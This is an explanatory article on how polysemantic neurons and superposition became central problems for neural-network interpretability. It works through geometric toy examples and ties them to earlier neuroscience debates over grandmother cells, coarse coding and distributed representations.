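# How polysemanticity and superposition came to be seen as the central obstacle to interpreting neural networks

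## Neurons, features and directions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of steps. Training sets the weights that govern those steps, but nobody chooses what the numbers in between will represent. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. A natural first step is to find the inputs that activate a single neuron and name it accordingly, for example "curve detector" or "dog head". This works for many neurons, but not all. Neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that no shared visual property explains all three responses. A single label cannot describe such a neuron, and nobody can tell from its activity alone whether the picture contains a cat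 or a car.

Researchers call a neuron of this kind polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Polysemanticity and superposition are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. The difference is geometric, and two small examples in the plane will show it once some terms are defined.

### Layers, activation vectors and neurons

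A typical layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, and tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The resulting list of numbers for one input is the layer's activation vector, and each position in the list is a neuron.

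A layer with two neurons produces two numbers per input, which are the coordinates of a point in a plane. A layer with a thousand neurons produces a point in a thousand-dimensional space, called its activation space, with one axis per neuron. A set of axes that gives every point exactly one set of coordinates is called a basis. The neuron axes form one basis, and rotating them together gives another.

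A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or equivalently an arrow in activation space. A single neuron is the special case with all the weight on one axis. The reading of an activation vector along a direction of length one is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. For the activation vector (3, 1) and the direction (1, 1)/√2, the reading is 4/√2, or about 2.83. The weighted sums in the next layer are readings of this kind, up to scale, so a later layer can read a direction that combines several neurons as easily as it can read one neuron.

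### What counts as a feature

The term "feature" is especially hard to define. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines it as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number computed from each image, and treats a network's features as directions. Two years later, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conceded in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition was hard to find. They considered three and wrote with the third in mind, which defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. This definition is awkward to apply in practice because what counts as a feature in one network depends on a larger network that may not exist.

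Researchers have not settled on what a "feature" is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits among the things they call features, and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes between the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network that carries the information, and the content, which is the property the vehicle represents. "Feature" can mean either, but it is clearer to use it for the content ("there is a car in the picture") and to call the vehicle a "direction". One can then ask how many features a layer represents, and the answer need not equal the number of neurons.

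Much of this literature also assumes that features combine by simple addition. If feature 1 has strength f₁ and direction w₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It allows a feature to be a complicated function of the pixels or words, since only the last step, from feature strengths to activations, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues point to word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". They also argue that such structure is to be expected because linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's arithmetic.

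### Why some axes are special

If a layer applied no nonlinear function, an engineer could rotate its activation space by any angle and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights without changing the network's output for any input. Each coordinate would then hold a different mixture of the old ones. Nothing about the network's behaviour would favour one set of coordinates over the other, so the meaning of coordinate 17, for example, would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

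A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. For example, the ReLU sends the point (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating the plane by 45° first moves the point to (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns it to (1, −1). The results differ, so rotating the layer changes what the network computes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues mostly reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis. Features often don't line up with neurons, and Elhage and colleagues note that a privileged basis only makes it sensible to ask whether they do.

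Experiments support the idea that the nonlinear function pulls representations towards its own axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, with activation functions whose special axes differed from the ordinary coordinates. The activation vectors clustered around the function's axes and not around the ordinary coordinates. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compared the usual tanh, which acts on each number separately, with a version that rescales the length of the whole vector and so treats every direction alike. Representations tended to form discrete clusters with the usual tanh and stayed continuous with the symmetric version. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and treats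 the individual neuron as an artefact of the functions that engineers choose. Bird's networks were small and only had to reconstruct images, so the results show that the mechanism exists, but not how strongly it acts in a large model.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, contain some spaces with a privileged basis and some without. Each word or word fragment (a token) gets a vector, and every layer reads from that vector through a matrix of weights and adds its result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Because all the reading and writing is linear, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning one could rotate it and adjust the matrices that touch it without changing the model's behaviour. The MLP layers, by contrast, typically have four times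 as many units as the stream has dimensions. They apply a nonlinear function to each unit, so they have neurons in the full sense.

Trained models did not fully fit this argument. Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers reach values up to twenty times those of any other coordinate, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such outliers among 1,280 dimensions. When they rotated a trained model whose normalisation step they had altered to treat all directions alike, its loss barely changed. They also trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. The outliers vanished from the stream, but these models performed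 as well as the original, so the network did not need the special coordinates.

They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Later experiments support the idea that Adam gives special status to axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) moved Adam's internal averages into a rotated basis and effectively eliminated the outliers. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a 12-million-parameter language model trained with plain gradient descent shows no privileged basis in its residual stream.

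### Two features, two mixed neurons, no crowding

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron, which *Zoom In* called "pure", responds to one. Superposition is a property of a layer's feature directions rather than of single neurons. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, meaning directions that are not all at right angles to each other.

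Take a layer with two neurons and two features, say "cat" with strength a and "car" with strength b. Let the cat direction be (1, 1)/√2 and the car direction (1, −1)/√2. The activations are then

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2  and  neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

A cat of strength 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), and a car of strength 1 gives (0.71, −0.71). The negative value is possible in a tanh layer but not in a ReLU layer. Neuron 1 responds equally to both, so an observer who looked only at it would face the cat-and-car puzzle. Neuron 2 also changes with both, so both neurons are polysemantic.

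Yet the layer has room for both features. Their directions are perpendicular, so reading along the cat direction gives (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2, which equals *a* regardless of *b*. Rotating the recorded activations by 45° gives one axis for cats and one for cars without losing information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation to illustrate that mixed neurons can arise from the choice of coordinates alone.

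Superposition can also occur without polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features can be in superposition in a word embedding, which has no neurons to be polysemantic. In a layer with neurons, superposition leads to polysemanticity because every feature direction must involve at least one neuron. If there are more features than neurons, at least one neuron must therefore be involved in two or more features.

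### Three features in a plane

Now keep the two neurons and add a third feature. Spread the three directions evenly, at 120° to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two is −1/2. No rotation helps, because a rotation preserves angles and a plane holds at most two perpendicular directions. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives

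h · w₁ = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃.

The first term is the signal. The other two are interference, the false signal that one active feature adds to the readout of another because their directions overlap. No choice of weighted sums can remove all of it, because no linear formula can recover three independent numbers from two.

A nonlinear step can do better, provided that the features are never negative. Here is what happens when each active feature has strength 1 and a ReLU follows the three readings:

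| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is exact. When two are active, the correct features are recovered at half their strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as for an input that contains none of them. Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder can distinguish those two inputs.

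How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If the three features are independent and each is active with probability p, then at p = 0.5 two or more are active on half of all inputs, and the scheme works poorly. At p = 0.05 this happens on about 0.7 per cent of inputs. Features with a small p are called sparse, and they seldom interfere with each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines sparsity as S = 1 − p.

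The alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third, always reading it as zero. For features of strength 0 or 1, the expected squared error is p for this arrangement and 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the triangle. At p = 0.05 these come to 0.05 and about 0.004, so the triangle's error is less than a twelfth as large. Above p ≈ 0.46 the triangle's error is larger. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for two features on a single line and find the crossover at p = ½.

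Wider layers can fit more directions than they have dimensions with much less overlap. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), known as the Welch bound. For three directions in a plane, the bound is exactly ½, which the triangle achieves, so no other arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound drops to 0.03. A high-dimensional space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but for exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. *Zoom In* cited this fact when it suggested why a network might mix features.

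*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) formally defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's, and a single decoder must recover all the features to within a stated tolerance. The cat-and-car layer fails the first condition. The triangle meets both once its features are sparse enough. Two directions in a plane that aren't perpendicular could also meet both, even though a plane has enough dimensions for two features, so Shi and colleagues add a count of recoverable features per dimension. The triangle scores 1.5, and only a score above 1 shows that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

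The triangle example assumes independent features, which makes the interference pure noise. Real features tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on lists of the words in Wikipedia passages and found that overlap between related words can help. For example, "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. The term "false signal" therefore describes interference best when features are unrelated.

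### Landmarks from the 1960s to 2022

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of network internals back to the 1960s. Most of the dates below come from that history, and the rest come from neuroscience, signal processing and the papers already discussed.

- **Late 1960s:** Jerzy Konorski writes of "gnostic neurons", brain cells that each stand for one thing.
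- **1969:** Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analyse which functions particular networks can and cannot represent.
- **1986:** Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues describe distributed representations, which spread a concept over many units.
- **1991:** Jeffrey Elman studies a recurrent network through the main directions of variation in its hidden states.
- **1996:** Bruno Olshausen and David Field publish their work on sparse coding.
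- **2006:** Emmanuel Candès and colleagues show when a few measurements suffice to recover a long, sparse vector.
- **2014:** Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualise what the filters of the image classifier AlexNet detect.
- **2014:** Christian Szegedy and colleagues find no special alignment between meaning and single neurons.
- **2015:** Andrej Karpathy and colleagues find neurons in recurrent networks that track quotation marks and line length.
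- **2017:** David Bau and colleagues compare the neurons of vision networks with rotated axes.
- **2017:** Chris Olah and colleagues publish *Feature Visualization*, which discusses neuron 4e:55.
- **2020:** *Zoom In* describes polysemantic neurons and applies the word "superposition" to a car feature spread over other neurons.
- **2021:** *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* sets out which parts of a transformer have a privileged basis.
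- **2022:** *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates superposition in small trained networks.

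## The older debate over whether one unit stands for one thing

Decades before anyone studied the neurons of an image classifier, neuroscientists were arguing about what a single cell can represent. Psychologists who built small neural networks took up the argument in the 1980s. In a local (or localist) representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns. Supporters of distributed codes worked out when a network can store more items than it has units, while critics worked out what goes wrong when the network must hold several items at once. Both results reappeared in research on superposition, mostly under new names.

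### Grandmother cells

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears upside down, from behind or in caricature. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still remembers a red dress and the blintzes he ate, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

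Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed in 1967 that the brain contains "gnostic" neurons, which each respond to one complex thing, such as a face or a place, and sit together in specialised areas of the cortex. He knew that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific patterns, and that damage to particular areas can make a patient lose one ability, such as recognising faces. Gross's laboratory then found cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys that responded selectively to hands and faces. Even the most selective face cells usually responded weakly to other faces too, so Gross suggests that a group of them may represent each face.

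Horace Barlow made the best-known case for single neurons in a 1972 paper built around five "dogmas". The first, reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, says that understanding the nervous system requires studying how cells interact, rather than some larger or smaller part. Another dogma linked perception to a small selection of active neurons, each standing for something about as complex as what a word describes. Yet Barlow rejected grandmother cells, because he thought one cell could not capture all aspects of a percept. He proposed that a few "cardinal" cells do so together. The name was a joke about William James's "pontifical" cell, the single cell to which all of consciousness would be attached, since cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

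### Recordings from human patients

The most famous evidence for selective neurons comes from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed each patient about 94 pictures in a first session. In a later session, they showed three to eight variants of every picture that had produced a response. One unit in the hippocampus fired at all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and weakly or not at all at the other 80 pictures. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name, which have no visual property in common that could explain the response.

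Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things. A "unit" in such recordings is either one neuron or the merged signal of several neurons that the electrode could not separate. Six of the eight were merged signals, so of the 30 single neurons among the 51, only 2 had two known triggers.

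Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not take this as strong support for grandmother cells. A session lasted about half an hour and covered a tiny part of what a patient could recognise. If each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of things a person knows, a set of 90 pictures would hardly ever include the right one. But the researchers did find pictures that triggered responses, which suggests that each neuron also responds to things the patient was not shown.

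### Why broad units can be more precise than narrow ones

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) made the classic case for representing each concept with many units, partly on the grounds that this helps a network generalise. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections of all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network now also predicts that gorillas like onions. A network with a separate chimpanzee unit needs some extra mechanism to generalise in this way.

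The other part concerns efficiency. Suppose that 100 on-off units have to encode the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. A local code divides the square into a 10 × 10 grid and assigns one unit to each cell, so the code takes 10 different values as the dot moves straight across the square.

Now give each unit a circle of radius r instead, with the centres scattered at random, and let the circles overlap. A unit is on whenever the dot is inside its circle. A line across the middle of the square cuts every circle whose centre lies within r of it, which is about 100 × 2r circles. The code changes each time the dot enters or leaves one, so it changes about 400r times, ignoring effects at the edges:

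| Code | Units active for one dot | Changes along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, one unit per cell | 1 | about 10 |
| Circles, r = 0.1 | about 3 | about 40 |
| Circles, r = 0.2 | about 13 | about 80 |

When each unit responds to a larger circle of values, the combination of active units locates a feature more precisely, even though each unit alone locates it less precisely. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding. They showed that for a feature with k continuous properties, the accuracy of a code with n units of radius r is proportional to n·r^(k−1). If the feature has six properties, such as the position and orientation of an edge in space, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

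The scheme fails when many dots are present, because two dots inside the same circle switch on the same unit and the pattern no longer shows where each one is. Hinton and colleagues' rule of thumb was that a circle should be about as wide as the distance between dots that are present together. More generally, they wrote that coarse coding works only if features are sparse. If each unit in a local code would already be active half the time, coarse coding can only make matters worse.

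They found the same condition for items with no positions in space. Take a network that must produce the meaning of a written word, where a meaning is a set of elements ("sememes") and each element belongs to a proportion p of all words. Instead of one unit per word, the middle layer has units that each respond to a set of w words and send a signal to every element in any of those words' meanings. Each word switches on u of these units, and an element becomes active only if all u of them support it. The correct elements always pass this test. An incorrect one passes by accident with probability

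f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u.

With u = 5 and w = 5, the probability that an incorrect element becomes active is 0.07 for p = 0.2 and about one in ten million for p = 0.01. With u = 40 and w = 160, there are four times as many words as units in the middle layer. An error is then almost certain at p = 0.1, but its probability is only 0.00012 at p = 0.01. By 1986 there was therefore a worked example of a layer that holds more items than it has units, with errors that become very rare when the elements to be read out are sparse. However, the example presents only one word at a time, which is easier than reading several at once.

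### What a selective neuron can prove

Jeffrey Bowers revived the argument for localist codes in 2009, in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*. He distinguished what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In a well-known model of reading that has one unit per word, the input "blur" also partly activates the unit for "blue", though that unit still codes only for "blue". Similarly, a face cell that fires weakly at other faces might still code for only one face.

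Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, answered that such recordings cannot settle the matter, because proving that a neuron responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. One study had found one neuron among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces. The neuron might have been responding to the whole face or to some detail that the other 26 lacked, and it might also have responded to other faces that the experimenters didn't show.

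They also pointed to an estimate by Quian Quiroga and colleagues that a familiar object activates about 2 in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, where the 2005 recordings were made. That is about two million of the region's billion neurons. The same group estimated that each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 objects, which Bowers had suggested might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that if each neuron responded to only one thing, and 2 in 1,000 neurons responded to each thing, a person could recognise at most 500 things, which is far too few.

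Their deeper objection is that "one thing" has no clear meaning. A person's grandmother is a definite individual, but most objects, such as a slice of toast, are encountered only once, so recognising them must draw on experience with similar objects. A localist could assign one unit to toast in general, but that unit would miss distinctions that matter in some contexts, such as how brown the toast is. Units for finer varieties would miss still finer distinctions. If every past slice has its own unit and all of them contribute to recognising the next one, the knowledge is spread over many units and the code is no longer local. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty in defining a "feature".

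Brain damage offers another test, because if single cells stood for single objects, some injuries should leave a person unable to recognise one familiar object but still able to recognise the rest. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing*, a paper accepted for publication in 2016, reports no such case. In a simulation by Hinton and colleagues, a network with 20 middle units learned 20 words. Removing one unit usually made several words slightly less reliable without erasing any of them. After such removals, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and in 83 of them it gave the exact meaning of another word. Patients with one form of dyslexia make similar mistakes, such as reading "peach" as "apricot". This evidence favours distributed codes, but it doesn't rule out grandmother cells that come in many copies, like the thousands the surgeon had to remove in Lettvin's story.

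### The superposition catastrophe

The localists' best argument was about what happens when several items are active at once. Christoph von der Malsburg described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here means adding patterns of activity together, whether or not there are more items than units.

Suppose that four units represent four words with these patterns:

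cat = (1, 1, 0, 0),  dog = (0, 0, 1, 1),  cup = (1, 0, 1, 0),  pen = (0, 1, 0, 1).

Each word has its own pattern, so a word that appears alone can be identified. But cat and dog together give (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do cup and pen, so a later layer cannot distinguish the two pairs. If each word had its own unit, each pair would activate a different set of units.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, tested whether a network would learn selective units on its own. They trained a recurrent network, one whose hidden layer feeds back into itself, to hold several words at once over the same units. It learned hidden units that each responded to one letter or one word, and it learned more of them as the number of words it had to hold increased. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, reports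 that networks trained to recall single items learned distributed codes instead. He concludes that selective neurons in the cortex may exist because short-term memory has to hold several things at once. The result is awkward for Plaut and McClelland, on the other side of the debate, because they prefer to let networks learn their own representations, and these networks learned localist ones.

A follow-up showed that the need to hold several items at once does not fully explain why networks learn selective units. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained a network with 200 hidden units to recall lists of up to nine words, drawn from 1,000 possible words of three sounds each. One version saw 30 of the words in training and the other saw 300. Training continued until each could recall a list of six familiar words half the time, which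 took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one. Only the version trained on 300 words could then recall new ones. Bowers and colleagues found localist codes in the networks that could handle new words. Earlier networks that recalled familiar lists but failed on new items had used distributed codes, so a network can hold several things at once without selective units.

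A distributed code can be unambiguous. The cat-and-car layer of the previous section, for example, keeps its two features separable. The four words above cause trouble because their patterns satisfy cat + dog − cup − pen = 0, and a different choice of four patterns would have avoided that. With more patterns than units, some equation of this kind always holds, as it did for the three features in a plane, but it causes little trouble if few items are active at a time. The catastrophe and coarse coding's need for sparse features both reflect this limit on how many items can be active at once.

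### Van Gelder's definition

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used "superposition" in yet another sense. He noticed that researchers applied "distributed" to very different things, from memories in the brain to holograms, and looked for what these had in common. In his thesis *Distributed Representation*, he concluded that the essence of distribution is "semantic superposition", meaning that the same resources represent several contents at once. For example, one set of connection weights in a network can store many associations, and no weight belongs to only one of them.

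This is a broader idea than the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, because it sets no condition on the number of items or resources. The cat-and-car layer is superposed in van Gelder's sense, but not in the later one. The LibreTexts chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* accepts that his definition may be right but objects that it does not separate neural networks from classical symbolic systems. Van Gelder himself became less sure, and wrote in a later encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, that defining distribution by how items correspond to resources "may be misguided".

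### Four shapes and four colours

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe compared several ways for on-off neurons to represent 16 kinds of object, made up of four shapes in four colours. He arranged these codes from local to distributed. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, returned to the example in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023), and argued that this single scale hides two separate strategies.

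| Code | Neurons needed | Pattern for a green square |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One "green square" neuron |
| Compositional | 8 | A "green" neuron and a "square" neuron |
| Dense | 4 | One of the 16 possible patterns over four neurons |

The local code needs the most neurons, but it is flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together, and a later neuron can pick out any set of objects by adding up the right inputs. The compositional code uses fewer neurons because it reuses the same colour and shape neurons for different objects. However, a red circle and a blue square activate the same four neurons as a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues had called this the binding problem, because the code does not record which colour goes with which shape. The dense code needs the fewest neurons, but it has no neuron for "green", and a weighted sum of its neurons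 cannot pick out most of the colours or shapes.

Olah calls the second strategy in the table "composition" and the third "superposition". Thorpe's remaining code mixes the two. For example, the sum of two neurons stands for green, and the sum of two others stands for square. A single neuron is polysemantic because it responds to several colours or several shapes, but the right combination of neurons still has a simple meaning.

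The two strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns. A group of m on-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the neurons must distinguish 2^n combinations, so n cannot exceed m. Eight neurons can hold eight such features. If only one item occurs at a time, the same eight neurons can hold 256 items, though reading them back takes a nonlinear step.

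Sparse features fall between these extremes. Suppose there are 100 features and at most two are active at a time. That leaves 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 combinations, and 13 on-off neurons have 8,192 patterns. This shows only that there are enough patterns, not that a network could learn such a code or that a later layer could read it easily.

Olah attributes good generalisation and huge capacity to different kinds of distributed code, though people commonly credit distributed codes in general with both. Generalisation comes from composition, where "green" means the same thing in every green object. Capacity beyond the number of neurons comes from superposition, which works only if most combinations are rare. Hinton and colleagues had seen part of the conflict between the two, noting that perpendicular patterns prevent interference but also remove the automatic generalisation that overlapping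 patterns provide. Olah also sets aside a third, trivial kind, in which the code is just a rotated local code.

### Mixed selectivity

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to irregular mixtures of the factors that matter in a task, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued that such mixtures are useful in themselves, for reasons unrelated to saving neurons.

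Hinton and colleagues give the example of a tiny language whose strings begin with *w* or *l*, continue with *i* or *e* and end in *g*. "Wig" and "leg" are words, but "weg" and "lig" are not. Suppose one neuron signals the first letter and another signals the vowel. A later neuron that compares a weighted sum of these signals with a threshold cannot fire for the two words alone. The letters *w*, *l*, *i* and *e* each appear once in the two words and once in the two non-words, so the sums for the words add up to the same total as the sums for the non-words. The sums for both words therefore cannot be above the threshold while the sums for both non-words are below it.

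Adding a neuron that fires only for *w* and *i* together solves the problem. There are 16 ways to sort the four strings into "yes" and "no". A weighted sum of the letter neurons can produce 14 of them, and including the extra neuron in the sum makes all 16 possible. The extra neuron has to combine the letter signals nonlinearly, because if it simply added them, the later neuron could have computed the same result itself.

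Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of the task's aspects, and the activity varied along many more independent dimensions than specialised neurons would have produced. The number of dimensions fell sharply on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the animals were using them, although a correlation cannot prove it. The researchers could still read each aspect of the task from the whole population after removing single neurons' selectivity for it.

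Superposition represents many features in fewer dimensions, which causes interference between them. Nonlinear mixed selectivity instead spreads a few variables over extra dimensions so that a simple readout can make more distinctions. Both produce neurons that respond to several things, so finding such a neuron is not enough to tell which one produced it.

### What interpretability researchers took over

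Olah wrote his note partly because people kept asking how superposition related to distributed representations. He openly borrowed Thorpe's example, made no claim to novelty and asked readers to tell him about earlier work that drew the same distinction. The note does not mention some of the relevant earlier work. Olah's condition that features must be sparse before a network can store more of them than it has neurons is close to what Hinton and colleagues had derived for coarse coding and word sets. Plaut and McClelland had proposed separating two properties of a code: how many neurons are active at a time, and how unrelated the things are that each neuron responds to. They called a neuron "multiplex" if it responded to several apparently unrelated things, which is almost word for word the later definition of a polysemantic neuron.

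But the earlier researchers wanted something different from these ideas. Plaut and McClelland cared about whether similar objects had similar patterns, and much less about whether anyone could interpret a single neuron. For someone trying to read a network, a multiplex neuron is a practical problem, and the natural next step is to look for combinations of neurons with simpler meanings. Olah separated composition from superposition with interpretation in mind, because a network built from composable parts can be understood part by part, without examining every possible combination.

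In 2017 Bowers also used research on deep networks as evidence against the distributed view, pointing out that dozens of studies had found highly selective units in them. Some of those studies recorded how a unit responded to many images, while others generated an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible. A generated image that resembles a single recognisable object shows what the unit responds to most. It doesn't show what else the unit would respond to, which is the question Plaut and McClelland had raised about face cells.

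## Reading networks one neuron at a time, and the neurons that did not fit

Selective units like the ones Bowers cited gave researchers in the 2010s a good reason to study image classifiers one neuron at a time. Most of these classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply each filter at every position of an image, producing a map of activations per filter. Researchers usually treat the whole map as one neuron and call it a unit, filter or channel.

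Some neurons seemed to detect things that nobody had asked the network to learn. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, cite a table-lamp neuron in a network trained only on scene labels, and a bicycle-wheel neuron in an object classifier. *Mechanistic?* (2024) lists similar work on language, which linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax and particular sequences of tokens. Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017) put the optimistic view most plainly, announcing that researchers could now visualise what every neuron in a strong vision model detects, from edges in the early layers, through textures and patterns, to parts of objects. If that was right, one could understand a network by listing what each neuron detects and then tracing the connections between neurons.

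The most thorough case for reading single neurons came in 2020, when Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Images generated to activate these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. When the researchers rotated such a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They could read a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, and neurons whose weights they set by hand behaved in largely the same way. They granted that these neurons might also respond to other things, but only rarely or weakly.

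### Neurons and random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) challenged this approach early on in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues instead collected the images with the highest readings along random directions in the activation space, both for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. These images seemed to have as much in common as the top images for neurons. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

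They judged the images by eye, without a score. That matters because the top images for almost any direction may look alike. Late layers tend to give similar images similar activation vectors, so if one picture of a white dog activates a direction strongly, others probably will too.

Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5 per cent of image locations where it was most active and compared them with the locations of each concept. The score was the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size need to overlap by only about 8 per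 cent to reach it.

Human raters agreed on an interpretation for 194 of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For those neurons, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels.

Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the activation vectors of the last convolutional layer. The rest of the network could undo the rotation before using the vectors, so the rotation lost no information and accuracy stayed the same. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested. If random directions were as meaningful as neurons, rotation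 should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many.

The two results are compatible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that a random direction can look meaningful, and Bau and colleagues showed that neurons match labelled concepts more often than random directions do. About a fifth of the concepts still had a detector after a full rotation, which is enough for someone browsing random directions to find sensible ones. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that Google's blog post announced, also reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons.

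Neither experiment shows that neurons are the best directions to read. In the cat-and-car layer described earlier, one rotation separates the two features perfectly, but a random rotation of a layer with 256 dimensions would almost never separate features this well. The scoring also hid mixed neurons. Bau and colleagues noted that one neuron could detect several concepts but kept only the best match, so a neuron for cats and cars would have counted as a detector for one of them.

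### Several facets of one concept

A neuron can respond to very different images and still have a single meaning. AlexNet's output neuron for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) gave this example in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* and called such neurons multifaceted.

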